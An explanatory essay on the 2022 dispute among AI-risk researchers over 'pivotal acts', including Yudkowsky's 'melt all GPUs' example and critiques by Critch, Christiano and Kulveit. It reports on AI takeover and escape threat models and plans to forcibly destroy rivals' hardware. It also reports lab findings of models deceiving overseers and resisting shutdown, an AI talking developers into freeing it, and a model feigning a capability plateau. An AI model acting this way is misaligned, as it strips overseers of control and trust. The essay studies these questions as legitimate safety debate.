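# The 2022 dispute over "pivotal acts" and its cost to AI governance work

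## What a pivotal act is and how destroying GPUs became the example

Researchers who worry about advanced AI use the term "pivotal act" for a single action that decisively improves humanity's odds of surviving the technology. They usually imagine someone using a very powerful AI to carry out the act, after which nobody could build an AI that destroys the world. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. To convey how large such an act would have to be, Yudkowsky used the example of destroying all the world's GPUs, the graphics processing units that do the computing for most large AI models. In 2022, people who agreed that AI could end in catastrophe argued publicly about the example and the thinking behind it.

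Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its makers intend, without harmful aims of its own. Both sides thought that an unaligned AGI could be fatal. They disagreed about what the first people to have an aligned AGI should do with it, and about whether anyone should plan for this in advance.

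### The plan behind the term

MIRI set out its strategy publicly years before the dispute, in an appeal to donors that worked backwards from a good long-run future (MIRI, 2017). MIRI argued that nobody yet knows what such a future should contain, so humanity needs a stable period to work this out without haste. First, someone has to end the "acute risk period", when some actor could destroy the world with AI and nothing reliably prevents it. That requires technology that does not exist yet. MIRI thought the most likely way to get it in time was an early AGI limited to a small set of science and engineering tasks. MIRI called this a "minimal aligned AGI". It would have only the abilities the job required, because each additional ability makes alignment harder.

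The builder could be anything from a small startup to a multinational collaboration, provided it had a technological lead and met a demanding standard of secrecy, trustworthy command and attention to alignment. MIRI believed no existing project met that standard. It also accepted that other, less likely routes deserved some of the world's effort. The appeal did not specify what the AGI would do to end the risk period, and the GPU example later filled that gap.

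### What counts as pivotal

Yudkowsky had written about the deciding step in 2015 on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles that he helped to found, and called it a "pivotal act". Arbital's *Pivotal act* now reserves the term for actions "that will make a large positive difference a billion years later", which excludes almost everything. Yudkowsky's examples of things that don't qualify include curing cancer, making a billion dollars on the stock market and proving the Riemann hypothesis, none of which would change the danger from AI.

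Yudkowsky labelled the term "guarded", meaning that people will be tempted to stretch it and should not. He had in mind a case where a funder who fears human extinction offers grants for "AI safety", and a researcher knows how to finish a paper on robotic vehicles and unemployment among truckers but not how to make something smarter than a human safe. The researcher writes the trucking paper and argues that it is relevant: unemployment slows growth, slower growth makes countries more hostile, and hostile countries are worse at avoiding an arms race in AI. No link in that chain is absurd, but the paper is one small influence among a great many and has almost no chance of changing the outcome by itself. Yudkowsky called this a bait-and-switch, because money offered to prevent extinction goes to ordinary academic work.

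Yudkowsky applied the same test to an example much closer to his own field, an AI confined so tightly that it can only report whether certain preselected theorems are provable. Such an AI could advance mathematics, which is useful to alignment research. But he knew of no theorem whose provability would save the world, so the AI fails the test unless someone identifies one.

The Arbital page uses a deck of cards to separate what is pivotal from what is merely helpful. AI research is the dealing of the cards. The aces are superintelligences, AIs far beyond human ability; a red ace is a good outcome and a black ace a disaster. Most cards are not aces (a chess program, a voice assistant), and the dealing goes on until an ace appears or some other card stops it. A joker that permanently keeps aces from appearing would matter enormously, though not necessarily for the better. A card that shifts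 the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal, even though the game continues. A card that slows the dealing by 1% is not pivotal, and neither is one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51%, though Yudkowsky calls the latter highly desirable. He drew no line between a gain of one percentage point and a gain of eighty, so the definition, though meant to be strict, leaves a wide range of cases to judgement.

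The 10%-to-90% card stands for the page's main positive example. Engineers have an AI that can design and deploy molecular machinery, but they have barred it from modelling human minds in any detail. They ask it for a device that scans human brains and runs them at high speed with as little error as possible. Then they upload some fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed, so that a century of thought takes less than four days. The fifty still have to solve alignment and might fail, so the uploading does not by itself save the world. But they are no longer racing everyone else at equal speed, and they have time to check their work. The uploads also meet the objection about pools and inputs, because they would not exist without the AI.

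In that example, nobody destroys anything or rules over anyone. Other candidates on the page include raising human intelligence well beyond its present ceiling and preventing all hostile superintelligences from arising, which "in the nice case" would be only temporary and cause acceptable collateral damage. The page lists a unified world government with powerful monitoring of dangerous technologies only as a borderline case.

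Engineers could use the concept to decide what a limited AI should be able to do. They would look for a pivotal act that an AI could perform with few other abilities, which would make the AI much safer to build. Safety alone is easy to achieve. Google Maps is safe in the relevant sense, and so is a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it, but neither can perform a pivotal act.

Until November 2021, "pivotal" covered catastrophes too. The older version of the Arbital page listed an unaligned AI taking over the universe as a pivotal event, since that would also make a large difference a billion years later. This was a nuisance in conversation because people who asked how hard the easiest pivotal act would be nearly always meant a good one, and the answer changes completely if destroying the world counts. The change came out of *Launch a nuclear weapon at every semiconductor fab on earth*, an exchange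 of comments on LessWrong, the forum that hosted much of the later debate. A reader asked whether anything besides solving alignment would count as pivotal. Another participant replied with a quote from the Arbital page, complained that its usage was confusing, and rewrote the page on 16 November with Yudkowsky's agreement. Since then "pivotal act" has meant good outcomes only, and the page calls the bad ones "existential catastrophes".

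### "Melt all GPUs"

The example had reached a wide readership one day earlier. In September 2021 Yudkowsky began a series of written conversations with researchers from other organisations, which MIRI later collected as *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*. His first partner was Richard Ngo, who worked on AI forecasting and governance and joined OpenAI that year. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, moderated. LessWrong's *Pivotal Acts*, an index of posts on the subject, dates the conversation's publication to 15 November.

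Ngo began by asking what kinds of AI Yudkowsky had in mind when he called alignment difficult. Yudkowsky replied that once AGI exists, only a very few actors will have it for, at best, three months to two years, and that one of them must do something in that time to stop the rest from destroying the world. He added that no act strong enough lies inside the Overton window, the range of proposals people can make in mainstream politics without being dismissed as extreme. He suspected that none was acceptable even within effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that many people in the field had ties to.

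So he used a stand-in, which was to build self-replicating machines of molecular size that operate in the open air and "use them (only) to melt all GPUs". In the same message he said this was not his real proposal, because the machines would have to handle the complexity of the open world, and aligning an AI to build them would take far more work than the job required. He had another act in mind that would be easier to align, but he didn't describe it beyond admitting that it too was outside the Overton window. He meant the GPU example to show how much power the real act would need and how unacceptable it would sound. The example also let him tell anyone who was outraged, "Don't worry, I don't actually plan on doing that."

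Taken literally, the example is not a complete pivotal act. A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that melting the existing chips achieves little unless something also stops manufacturers from making new ones.

Yudkowsky wrote that he "usually" dealt with the problem this way, so the example was probably older than its first prominent appearance in print. It does not appear in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a group chat from the same month that MIRI (2021) published on 11 November. Its reasoning is otherwise much the same, including the window of three months to two years and the AI-designed nanosystems. In a preface, Yudkowsky passed on a warning from Andrew Critch, then a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, that pessimism about coordination between AGI developers can be self-fulfilling, because people who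 think coordination is impossible will not try it. The following spring, Critch became the most persistent critic of pivotal acts.

The second prominent statement came on 5 June 2022 in *AGI ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), a long numbered list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. MIRI (2022) said the post covered why catastrophe looked likely and why the research community, MIRI included, was failing to prevent it. The sixth item repeats the example, now as "burn all GPUs", with a more careful account of its purpose. Yudkowsky called it "a mild overestimate for the rough power level" of what someone would have to do to stop others from destroying the world in the following six months or three years. He said it also mildly overestimated the level of machine cognition involved.

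His denial depends on the word "overestimate", as he explained in a parenthesis. If nothing weaker than burning the GPUs would work, burning them would be the minimal pivotal act and therefore the correct answer, and he could no longer say that he didn't advocate it.

Yudkowsky explicitly disowned burning GPUs both times, but he still held that the first developers of AGI must carry out some act nearly as powerful and roughly as far outside ordinary politics if anyone was to survive. He also wrote that he expected every known candidate to remain outside the Overton window. Anyone who reported that he wanted to burn the world's GPUs had misread him, but it was fair to conclude that he wanted whoever first had an aligned AGI to do something comparably drastic with it.

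### The texts of 2022

Most of the public argument took place within two months, with one substantial addition in the autumn.

- **19 April.** Critch (2022), in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, argues that the mere intention to shut down rival AGI projects by force does harm, long before anyone can act on it.
- **5 June.** Yudkowsky publishes "AGI Ruin".
- **7 June.** Raemon (2022), in *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, sends readers back to the Arbital definition. Raemon is the username of Raymond Arnold, a member of the team that runs LessWrong.
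- **17 June.** Critch answers "AGI Ruin" with *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. The second post introduces the "pivotal process", in which several states and companies bring about the same large change in separate steps.
- **19 June.** Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, responds to "AGI Ruin" at length and rejects the notion of a pivotal act as misguided. Paul Christiano had led alignment research at OpenAI and by then ran his own nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center.
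- **8 October.** Soares (2022), in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, takes up the objection that a small group should not have so much control over humanity's fate.

Critch's first post responded to an argument he had heard "repeatedly from dozens of people" in and around the effective altruist and rationalist communities (the latter centred on LessWrong). They argued that the first group to build a safe AGI should use it to destroy the hardware of all the others, for instance with nanotechnology aimed at GPUs. Some were joking or half joking. At community events, people told him that a certain lab should melt all the chip factories as soon as it had AGI, then backed down when he pressed them. But by his count at least a dozen did not back down, and told him that shutting down other labs by force was the only morally right thing for an AGI lab to do. The post does not name Yudkowsky,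 and it cannot have been a response to "AGI Ruin", which came out almost seven weeks later.

This is one person's recollection, without names, and Critch thought that only a minority held the view and that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not share it. He also did not trace it to Yudkowsky. Still, if the recollection is roughly accurate, people were already seriously endorsing plans very similar to the GPU example, and a disclaimer in Yudkowsky's own writing could not change that. Even with the disclaimer, Critch was "not entirely sure" after reading "AGI Ruin" whether the passage advocated that AGI developers plan to burn other people's GPUs, and he thought a reader could certainly take it that way.

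### How the meaning drifted

Raemon's post of 7 June addressed a different confusion. People were applying the term "pivotal act" to anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades, which the guarded definition was supposed to prevent. He thought most of them had picked the term up from context without reading the Arbital page. He had only begun to hear it in 2020, five years after Yudkowsky wrote it up, and it spread quickly once MIRI released the 2021 conversations. A commenter added a qualification, that a delay can count if it comes with a second plan that uses the extra years to achieve lasting safety, or if it can continue for as long as the work takes.

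Other readers thought the problem was the term itself. One wanted to drop it for drawing a sharp line between actions that differ only by degree. Raemon was open to that, but he preferred that people who disliked the concept stop using the word rather than water down its meaning. Another reader questioned the authority of the Arbital page, suspecting that the "AI alignment researchers" whose usage it reports were about half a dozen people talking in MIRI's office. That may be unkind, but it helps to explain why the term's meaning drifted. A handful of colleagues had agreed on a definition, and the term was now being used across a forum where most people had never seen it.

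Mayer (2023), in *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are*, found that many people took "pivotal act" to mean some dystopian version of deploying AGI to take over the world. Two other terms help distinguish pivotal acts from conquest. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, introduced "singleton" for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level" that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in power large enough for one actor to dominate all others. Christiano describes it as "overwhelming hard power".

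The Arbital definition of a pivotal act requires neither. Uploading fifty researchers to work on alignment, for example, would not involve governing anyone. But anyone able to destroy every GPU on Earth over the objections of every government would have a decisive strategic advantage at that moment, however they went on to use it. Yudkowsky chose the GPU example to indicate a level of power, but it looked much more like world domination than the general concept does, so Mayer's readers had some excuse.

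How plausible the scenario seems depends on "takeoff", the passage from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI. Yudkowsky and Christiano debated it in the September 2021 conversations. In MIRI's summary, Yudkowsky argued for a hard takeoff, in which AGI arrives by surprise and very quickly becomes able to save or destroy the world. Christiano argued for a soft takeoff, in which existing methods scale up steadily over decades and their effects grow gradually and predictably. In a hard takeoff, a single developer may for a while have a system that nobody else can match, and someone has to decide what to do with it. In a soft takeoff, many developers will have systems of similar strength, and any one of them is much less likely to be able to perform a pivotal act.

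## The case that one group must act decisively

Yudkowsky made his case for a pivotal act in the 2021 conversations and again, more tersely, in points 4 to 7 of "AGI Ruin". He asked anyone summarising Ngo and Yudkowsky not to single out one idea as his main one, because what he stresses depends on what the other person doesn't yet accept. He never laid out his case as a numbered argument, so the numbering here is a reconstruction, though every step is his.

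1. Soon after one group can build AGI, several others can. At best there is a period of three months to two years in which only a very few actors have it.
2. At least one of the others will build it unsafely, and one is enough to destroy the world.
3. If the leading developers all refrain from building it, they only delay this.
4. Somebody with a safe AGI must therefore use it to stop everyone else, while few actors have one.
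5. No AI weak enough to be harmless can do that.

"AGI Ruin" adds a rough estimate to the first step, that five other actors will be able to destroy the world two years after the leader can. Yudkowsky's example of a careless builder was Facebook AI Research, whose leaders, he wrote, openly disdained all talk of AGI safety.

He granted that a pact among the leaders would buy time. But GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so building AGI takes a smaller and smaller share of the world's computing power, and increasingly weak actors can do it. He thought only a complete worldwide halt to progress in both hardware and software would remove the deadline. He also thought the job required an AGI, because if it didn't, people could do it today, and he knew of no way they could.

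The last step is the claim that there are no "weak pivotal acts", meaning pivotal acts that an AI could perform while too weak to be dangerous. Yudkowsky argued that an AI that is safe merely because it is weak can't do much that people couldn't already do themselves. In his view, people can't solve the problem themselves because they face opponents of about equal strength who don't want it solved. They would therefore need a system that can do things they couldn't work out how to do, and such a system would no longer be weak enough to be safe. His example of a harmless plan was having GPT-4 post scientifically literate arguments on Twitter, which he thought would be "cool" but would not stop Facebook from destroying the world six months later.

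This argument works well against plans to do what people already do with more computers, but less well against a narrow tool with one superhuman skill. A chess program beats every human player and endangers nobody, so an AI can be harmless without being limited to human performance. Some other narrow skill might give the tool's owner enough leverage over AI development. Yudkowsky doubted this because people had looked for such a skill and nobody had named one. That is some evidence against it, but the community that searched was small and could have missed one.

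Critch still accepted the claim but drew the opposite lesson from it. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he quoted it, called it important, and argued that if nothing one group can do alone is both safe and sufficient, then no group should try to act alone.

### What the job demands of the AI

The argument is as much about engineering as about politics. The choice of act determines how capable the AI has to be, and a more capable AI is harder to make safe. An AI that can stop every rival project can also kill everyone. Its builders can't make it safe by keeping it weak, so they have to build a powerful AI that reliably refrains from doing so. Yudkowsky compared it to a nuclear core, which stays safe only because someone actively maintains certain design properties.

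He used this to test alignment proposals, asking how each one could be used to align a system that could shut down all the GPUs in the world. He wrote that many clever-sounding ideas fail at once, because the resulting AI either couldn't do anything that powerful or could but would be no easier to align than before.

Yudkowsky used an analogy about cars to explain to Ngo why it would be hard to build an AI that has the one necessary ability and lacks the rest. It is very hard to train a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones, since nearly everything it learns about driving red cars also applies to blue ones. At best, he argued, you get a system that could drive blue cars but refuses to. This is somewhat at odds with MIRI's 2017 plan for an AGI with only the abilities its job required. By 2021 Yudkowsky described the restriction mostly as a limit on what the AI thinks about. He expected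 98% of the first workable solution to be keeping the AI from thinking about unneeded topics close to dangerous inventions, and the other 2% to be letting it think about one dangerous topic without coming up with a strategy that kills everyone.

Yudkowsky considered designing molecular machines lethally dangerous, but less so than writing AI code or modelling human psychology in great detail. When Ngo suggested that the pivotal act might be to make progress on alignment faster than humans can, Yudkowsky objected that this would require the AI to work in both of the more dangerous areas. He argued that anyone who could align an AI well enough for that would do better to perform an easier pivotal act first. Ngo called this a crux, meaning that changing his mind about it would change his conclusion.

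"AGI Ruin" also argues that the builders can't learn to burn all the GPUs through a thousand failed attempts, because other people would notice. The AI has to practise on cheaper and safer tasks, and both its skill and its good behaviour have to carry over to something it has never done.

In October 2022, Soares said he preferred the term "alignment" to "AI safety", because "AI safety" suggests that people win if they can build an AGI that does no harm, even if it is useless. He thought the hard part was building an AGI that is both safe and capable of ending the acute risk period, and he wanted to drop the "AI safety" label if it led researchers to work on the easier problem instead.

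Following Yudkowsky, he counted an AGI as "safe" if deploying it carried no more than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people. He did not think those odds were good, but he thought that anyone who could get a pivotally capable AGI down to 50% would already have solved most of the alignment problem and could push the risk much lower with little more work. One reader asked whether, if two copies of the Earth each deployed the AGI, the chance of disaster on both would be 25%, as with two coin flips, or close to 50%, because the design is either sound or it isn't. The answer affects his claim that the risk could easily be pushed lower. A team that is unsure whether its design works can reduce the figure by checking, but checking alone doesn't help if the design fails at random half the time.

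### Whether one unsafe builder is enough

The steps about rivals and deadlines drew the least disagreement. Christiano agreed with much of them in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He thought catastrophically risky systems could exist soon, probably without a strong consensus that they were dangerous, and he expected little time between weak AI and very strong AI. He also called "don't build powerful AI systems" a difficult policy problem because it needs a kind of international coordination that has often failed even when the temptation to cheat was smaller.

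Rob Bensinger, who handled communications at MIRI, pressed the point in the discussion of Soares's essay. He argued that as computing gets cheaper and training methods get more efficient, a consumer will one day be able to train a world-destroying AGI on a home computer, and he asked what is supposed to prevent that. The reader he was debating sensibly answered that governments and large companies will have far stronger AI than any individual, so they wouldn't need to stop someone from building an AGI at home if they could contain it afterwards by denying it resources and exposing its plans.

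That would work only if defence could keep up with attack. Another participant in the debate described the hard case, in which nearly everyone builds helpful, law-abiding AGIs but a secret military laboratory accidentally builds a hostile one. He thought Yudkowsky would expect the hostile AGI to beat all the others, because Yudkowsky saw no defence against self-replicating molecular machines. The participant himself had no firm view.

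One reply cited experiments with the board game Hex, in which AIs of different sizes played each other. A player needed about twice its opponent's computing power to win two games in three. The same odds result if each side draws one random number per unit of computing power and the highest number wins, since each side's chance of winning then equals its share of the total computing power. Under that rule, the world's governments would be strong favourites against one laboratory. But a coalition with 99 times its opponent's computing power would still lose one contest in a hundred, and in this case the loss would be permanent.

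The argument then moved to nuclear weapons. One side held that no shield can outlast the strongest weapon, so whoever strikes first wins. The other pointed out that the nuclear powers already share a planet without shields, because each could retaliate after a first strike. The first side answered that governments fear losing their citizens and cities, whereas an AGI with backup copies on their way into space might regard the ruin of the Earth as a small loss. Nobody in the exchange had evidence about weapons that don't exist, so the claim that one unsafe AGI suffices is still a guess about future technology. The argument depends heavily on that claim, because if a well-equipped majority can contain a rogue, nobody has to stop every other project in advance.

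### Christiano's alternative to a single act

Christiano mainly disagreed with the step from "the danger is real" to "somebody must perform one enormous act". He wrote in the same post that no particular act needs to be pivotal, because aligned AIs can lower the risk in several ways at once. They can advance alignment research, demonstrate convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous, and use up what he called "free energy", the openings that a hostile AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. For example, a hostile AI that arrived first could take any profitable jobs that only an AI can do and exploit any computer flaws that only an AI can find. Years of work by aligned systems would leave far fewer of these openings.

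He also thought AIs would start helping in small ways, by suggesting ideas, spotting problems with them and proposing fixes, long before they could double the speed of AI research. By the time they could do that, they should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly. Yudkowsky doubted that people could check an AI's contributions to alignment. Christiano replied that in practically every field of research, checking a solution is much easier than finding one.

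Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, when a failure would be fatal, but he argued that they can learn from experiments and failures before then. If they can learn a lot, the first critical try comes after a long series of attempts on slightly weaker systems.

A weakness of his alternative is that research results and demonstrations help only if the people building AI act on them, and he was not optimistic that they would. In his post, he agrees with Yudkowsky that the world might respond to a recognised AI risk in a totally unproductive way, and says that COVID had lowered his confidence further. If aligned AIs produce an excellent safety method and one developer ignores it, the outcome again depends on whether the others can contain what that developer builds.

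Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, had a plan that addresses this more directly. Researchers find a way to align AI that takes few resources compared with making it capable. Nearly everyone adopts it for that reason, and regulation covers the rest. Shah expected Yudkowsky to say that this is itself a pivotal act, and that it depends on a magically efficient alignment method nobody will have in time. If so, they disagreed mainly about how hard alignment is, rather than about the word "pivotal".

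Shah had more trouble with people who deferred to Yudkowsky. When he described the plan to them, they looked for a single dramatic event, didn't find one, and concluded that everyone would die. One reader who counted himself among those influenced by Yudkowsky protested that he didn't think that way. Still, the confusion shows how much of the case for decisive action depends on which meaning of "pivotal act" a person has in mind. If it is anything that ends the acute risk period, then survival requires one more or less by definition. The claim that survival requires one group to do one drastic thing is much stronger, and that was the one Christiano rejected. (He also had a separate objection to the amount of hard power such a group would need.)

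### Kulveit and Bensinger on sudden change

Jan Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group, wanted people to stop using the term "pivotal act". In a June 2022 reply to Raemon, he wrote that it puts an artificial break into the range of possible actions and encourages people to think up heroic ones. Engineers don't usually make complex systems safe through heroic changes.

His example was a nuclear power plant. Designers make it safe by intervening at many points in the chain of causes and adding layers of defence, so that one failure doesn't lead to the next. He admitted that heroism can work. Firefighters might save a reactor with emergency cooling, and an armed team that stormed the control room at Chernobyl and shut the plant down would have prevented the disaster. But most of a plant's safety doesn't come from heroism, and he thought the same would be true of AI.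 He thought the idea of a pivotal act replaced a messy problem with a tidy one that was harder to solve, and he challenged readers to name any pivotal acts from the last three billion years.

Bensinger thought the rule that complex situations rarely turn on one event was much too general. It doesn't help people recognize when they are in the exception, he argued, and "you just die if you over-rely on the heuristic." AGI would be unprecedented, so he thought little could be inferred about it from the scarcity of earlier pivotal acts. He thought Kulveit's approach felt more hopeful because it was vague, while anyone who describes a sequence of concrete events has to face the difficulties. He thought people in effective altruism had mostly erred by refusing to get concrete.

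Kulveit complained that this misstated him. He had said that people mostly don't make complex systems safe through heroic changes, not that heroism never matters. He preferred to think in terms of "steering forces" such as profit, professional culture and the usefulness of alignment tools to developers who want better products. He thought enough of these could change the trajectory without any event that looked important at the time, though he did not claim that commercial incentives alone would be enough.

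In *Continuity Assumptions* (2022), Kulveit traced the disagreement to different assumptions about how AI progresses. Some researchers expect capabilities to jump from one level to another, while others expect progress that may be extremely steep but still passes through the levels in between. Those who expect a jump divide systems into weak ones, which can neither kill you nor help you, and strong ones, which can do both. They divide acts into "weak" and "pivotal" in the same way. If progress is continuous, there are also systems that are fairly general but bad at planning to kill everyone, and systems that try to deceive their developers but do it badly. Developers can test alignment methods on these systems, watch for warning signs, and slow down when progress gets steeper. Kulveit added that none of this guarantees safety, since people could align each individual system almost perfectly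 and still end up powerless in a world they no longer understood.

Bensinger argued that people will have to act fast if two of his beliefs about AGI are true. He thought AGI was an invention that nobody had made yet, and that inventions go from not working to working. He also thought general intelligence was powerful because so many subjects need the same skills. In his view, it is easier to build an AI that is an excellent physicist and could become a decent chemist than one that can never learn chemistry however many textbooks it reads. He denied that his conclusion rested on a general taste for sudden change or a theory about the nature of change.

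Kulveit and Bensinger came closest to agreement when they each estimated the odds for the approach the other favoured. Kulveit put the chance that a deliberately planned pivotal act would be the solution at about 2–5%. Bensinger gave about the same odds that, if anything saves the future, it will be a pivotal process, Critch's alternative involving many actors.

Bensinger was right that a slogan about complex systems can't settle what AGI will be like. But the power plant comparison raises a question people can investigate, which is whether several imperfect protections add up. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, assume that every alignment technique may fail under some conditions, and they ask whether the techniques fail independently or share their failures. Suppose a developer uses three protections, each of which fails one time in ten. If the failures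 are independent, all three fail together one time in a thousand. If one cause defeats all three, such as an AI clever enough to see what its overseers are looking for, they fail together one time in ten. Kulveit's layers would help a great deal in the first case and hardly at all in the second, and the second is roughly what Yudkowsky expects of a superintelligence.

The dispute continued after 2022. When Yudkowsky and Soares published their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, several reviewers objected that it assumes a discontinuity in AI development. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, a question posted on LessWrong, collects these objections ("foom" is slang for an AI improving itself explosively). The sceptics ask why developers can't correct AI's alignment as they go if it grows stronger gradually.

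### Which comes first, useful AI or lethal AI

A commenter on Kulveit's post framed the question without assuming a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Even if progress is perfectly smooth, at some point an AI becomes able to kill everyone if its developers lose control of it, and at some point people working with an AI become able to perform a pivotal act. The commenter took Yudkowsky to be claiming that the lethal point comes first. If it does, developers have to work with AI that could kill everyone before they can use AI to end the danger.

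Kulveit wanted to steer towards a world in which no single AI can ever kill everyone. The commenter thought this was desirable but doubted it was realistic, because defenders would have to be ready for molecular machines, engineered plagues, attacks on the power grid and attempts to trick governments into nuclear war, all before any out-of-control AI could use them. Defenders would also have to obey the law and work with AIs they didn't fully trust, while a hostile AI would face neither constraint. A military, for example, might refuse to give an AI full access to the computers that control its nuclear weapons, even to defend those computers.

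Gentler pivotal acts also face the problem of which technology arrives first. In a comment on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Bensinger proposed one in which emulated human researchers would find dangerous AI projects and intervene. The reader who had defended government action much preferred this to burning GPUs, but pointed out that emulating a brain probably takes long experiments on real brains. AI might well become dangerous before anyone finished those experiments.

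In 2021 Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky's model of intelligence ruled out AIs that make dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky replied that it ruled out very little. He said that if somebody found a pivotal act that consisted only of proving theorems, it would immediately become the obvious research to pursue. As an example, he imagined aliens who would trade an aligned superintelligence for a proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. In that case, he said, one might train a "shallow" mind that had memorised an enormous number of proof patterns and searched through them very deeply, without understanding mathematics as people do.

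Ngo was thinking of a stronger AI, one that understands mathematics better than people do. Yudkowsky thought an AGI at the level of a "village idiot", trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, but he had "more concern about the Einstein level". He suspected that people prove theorems with much the same reasoning they use to make tools and deal with each other, so an AI that was good enough at mathematics would become good at those things too.

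By mid-2026 AI was solving research problems in mathematics. It had at least partly solved as many as eight of the ten problems in a challenge called First Proof, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. The Washington Post (2026) reported that in mid-May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. The mathematician Daniel Litt told Scientific American that AI's capabilities had clearly been improving very fast and that he expected AI tools to help him do the best work of his life.

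AI has made dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone, so the answer to Ngo's question is yes. This is evidence for Christiano's view that AI becomes very useful before it becomes lethal. How far it counts against the more anxious part of Yudkowsky's answer depends on how these systems work. If they rely on a vast store of shallow patterns, it counts for little, because he had already allowed that such a mind might be safe. If they understand mathematics as deeply as people do, his worry looks exaggerated, though he can fairly reply that he never ruled such progress out.

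These results do much less to weaken Yudkowsky's claim that no weak pivotal act exists, since his own list of achievements that are *not* pivotal includes a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* (azsantosk, 2022), a LessWrong post, does try to build a pivotal act out of theorem-proving. The owners of a mathematical AI would use it to earn at least $100 billion, for instance in finance or materials science. They would spend the money on an international intelligence agency that tracked dangerous AGI research, with the AI helping it break codes, and would then win support for a worldwide ban. azsantosk admitted to having thought much less about that last step. A commenter remarked that these were really two plans, one for making a lot of money and one for saving the world with it, and azsantosk agreed. Only the first plan needs the AI, and the second is ordinary politics,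 as Yudkowsky's dilemma predicts for any plan built around a harmless machine.

AI's success in mathematics also doesn't mean that it will succeed at alignment. Mathematicians can have a proof written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so they don't have to trust the AI that found it or follow its reasoning. This is the clearest example of Christiano's point about checking, but alignment researchers have no program that can check whether an AI is safe. An AI's proposal for controlling its successor might be wrong, or even dishonest, in ways that take years to discover.

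Problems with controlling AI have appeared well before any pivotal ability. In laboratory tests, researchers have seen models deceive their overseers and try to avoid being shut down. This supports Yudkowsky's fifth step, that powerful AI isn't safe by default. It doesn't show that the lethal point comes before the pivotal one, because these models have reached neither point. They look more like Kulveit's intermediate systems, which are strong enough to misbehave in worrying ways but weak enough for their developers to catch them.

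He hoped that developers who saw this would slow down or stop. One commenter on his post expected competition to rule out a pause, and thought a year or two would be too short to solve the hard safety problems anyway. Kulveit answered that people might by then have learned from a small AI disaster that the technology is dangerous. Another commenter asked how developers would know when to stop, since a misaligned AI might pretend to have levelled off at about human ability until it was much stronger.

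## The objection that planning such an act does harm in advance

In April 2022 Critch argued that a plan to shut down everyone else's AI projects does damage as soon as a team adopts it, even if the team never builds an AGI. This objection to pivotal acts does not depend on how suddenly AI improves, or on whether useful AI arrives before lethal AI.

*Pivotal Act Intentions* asks readers to imagine running an institution that hopes to prevent human extinction by using its own AGI, or an ally's, to forcibly shut down all other AGI projects. "Forcibly" here means by any method that violates, or threatens to violate, private property or the norms of public communication. The institution might hack into competitors' computers and destroy their data, release tiny robots that find and wreck AI hardware without directly hurting anyone, or generate mass media campaigns to get competitors closed by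 legal means. It might also demonstrate one of these powers and threaten to use it.

### From the plan to the damage

The harm starts with recruitment, because a team planning a pivotal act needs people who are willing to be hostile to the rest of the world, or at least to tolerate such hostility. Those people will distrust neighbouring institutions and struggle to work with them in good faith. The institutions will then stop wanting to cooperate with the team or support it.

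The same attitude causes trouble inside the team. A few founders can keep up a feeling of "us against the world", but as the team grows, its members know each other less well and move between it and other institutions. A new recruit who questions the plan sounds like an outsider. Colleagues start to suspect that some people will defect, and the team becomes hard to manage. Two months later, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch wrote that a chief executive who hires developers willing to attack other companies for the greater good has to wonder whether one of them will slip out with a thumb drive and turn an AGI on their employer.

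If the team obtains a powerful technology, its members will feel pressure to use it, because they have waited years to make a difference and competitors may soon be able to defend themselves or shut the team down. Critch thought this pressure would make it hard to stop the team from doing something rash that increased the risk of extinction.

Rival developers react too, by hurrying and taking more risks. If the winner of the race will control all later AI, each of the others stands to lose its influence over the future and its chance to try its own ideas about alignment. Rivals also become afraid when people who leave the team reveal that it is willing to invade their property. They may fear for their physical safety, since a raid on their hardware could go wrong and injure them. Critch expected frightened people to take still more risks.

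Critch gave no cases to support these predictions about how people in organisations behave. The prediction that hostile plans cause internal distrust seems the least certain, because armed forces employ huge numbers of people on such plans without collapsing. But armed forces have legal authority, discipline and secrecy rules that an AI company lacks. The effects on rivals depend on the plan leaking, which seems likely if it requires a large staff.

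One reader added a danger that Critch had not listed. An AI that wanted to escape its developers' control might tell them that they could stop the dangerous AI companies only by setting it free. A team that had planned for years to stop those companies would be easy to persuade. Another participant replied that an AGI able to make such an argument in English would either already be far too capable to be safe, or show that its developers had solved alignment for limited systems. That reply now looks wrong, because ordinary chatbots discuss world strategy fluently and fit neither description.

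### The step Critch rejects

Critch had heard the case for such plans from dozens of people, and he set it out in three steps.

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its developers align it extremely carefully.
2. If the first group to develop AGI makes it safe but allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably develop an unsafe AGI that kills everyone.
3. Therefore the first group should use its AGI to build weapons that destroy the other groups' hardware, such as nanotechnology aimed at GPUs or drones carrying small electromagnetic charges.

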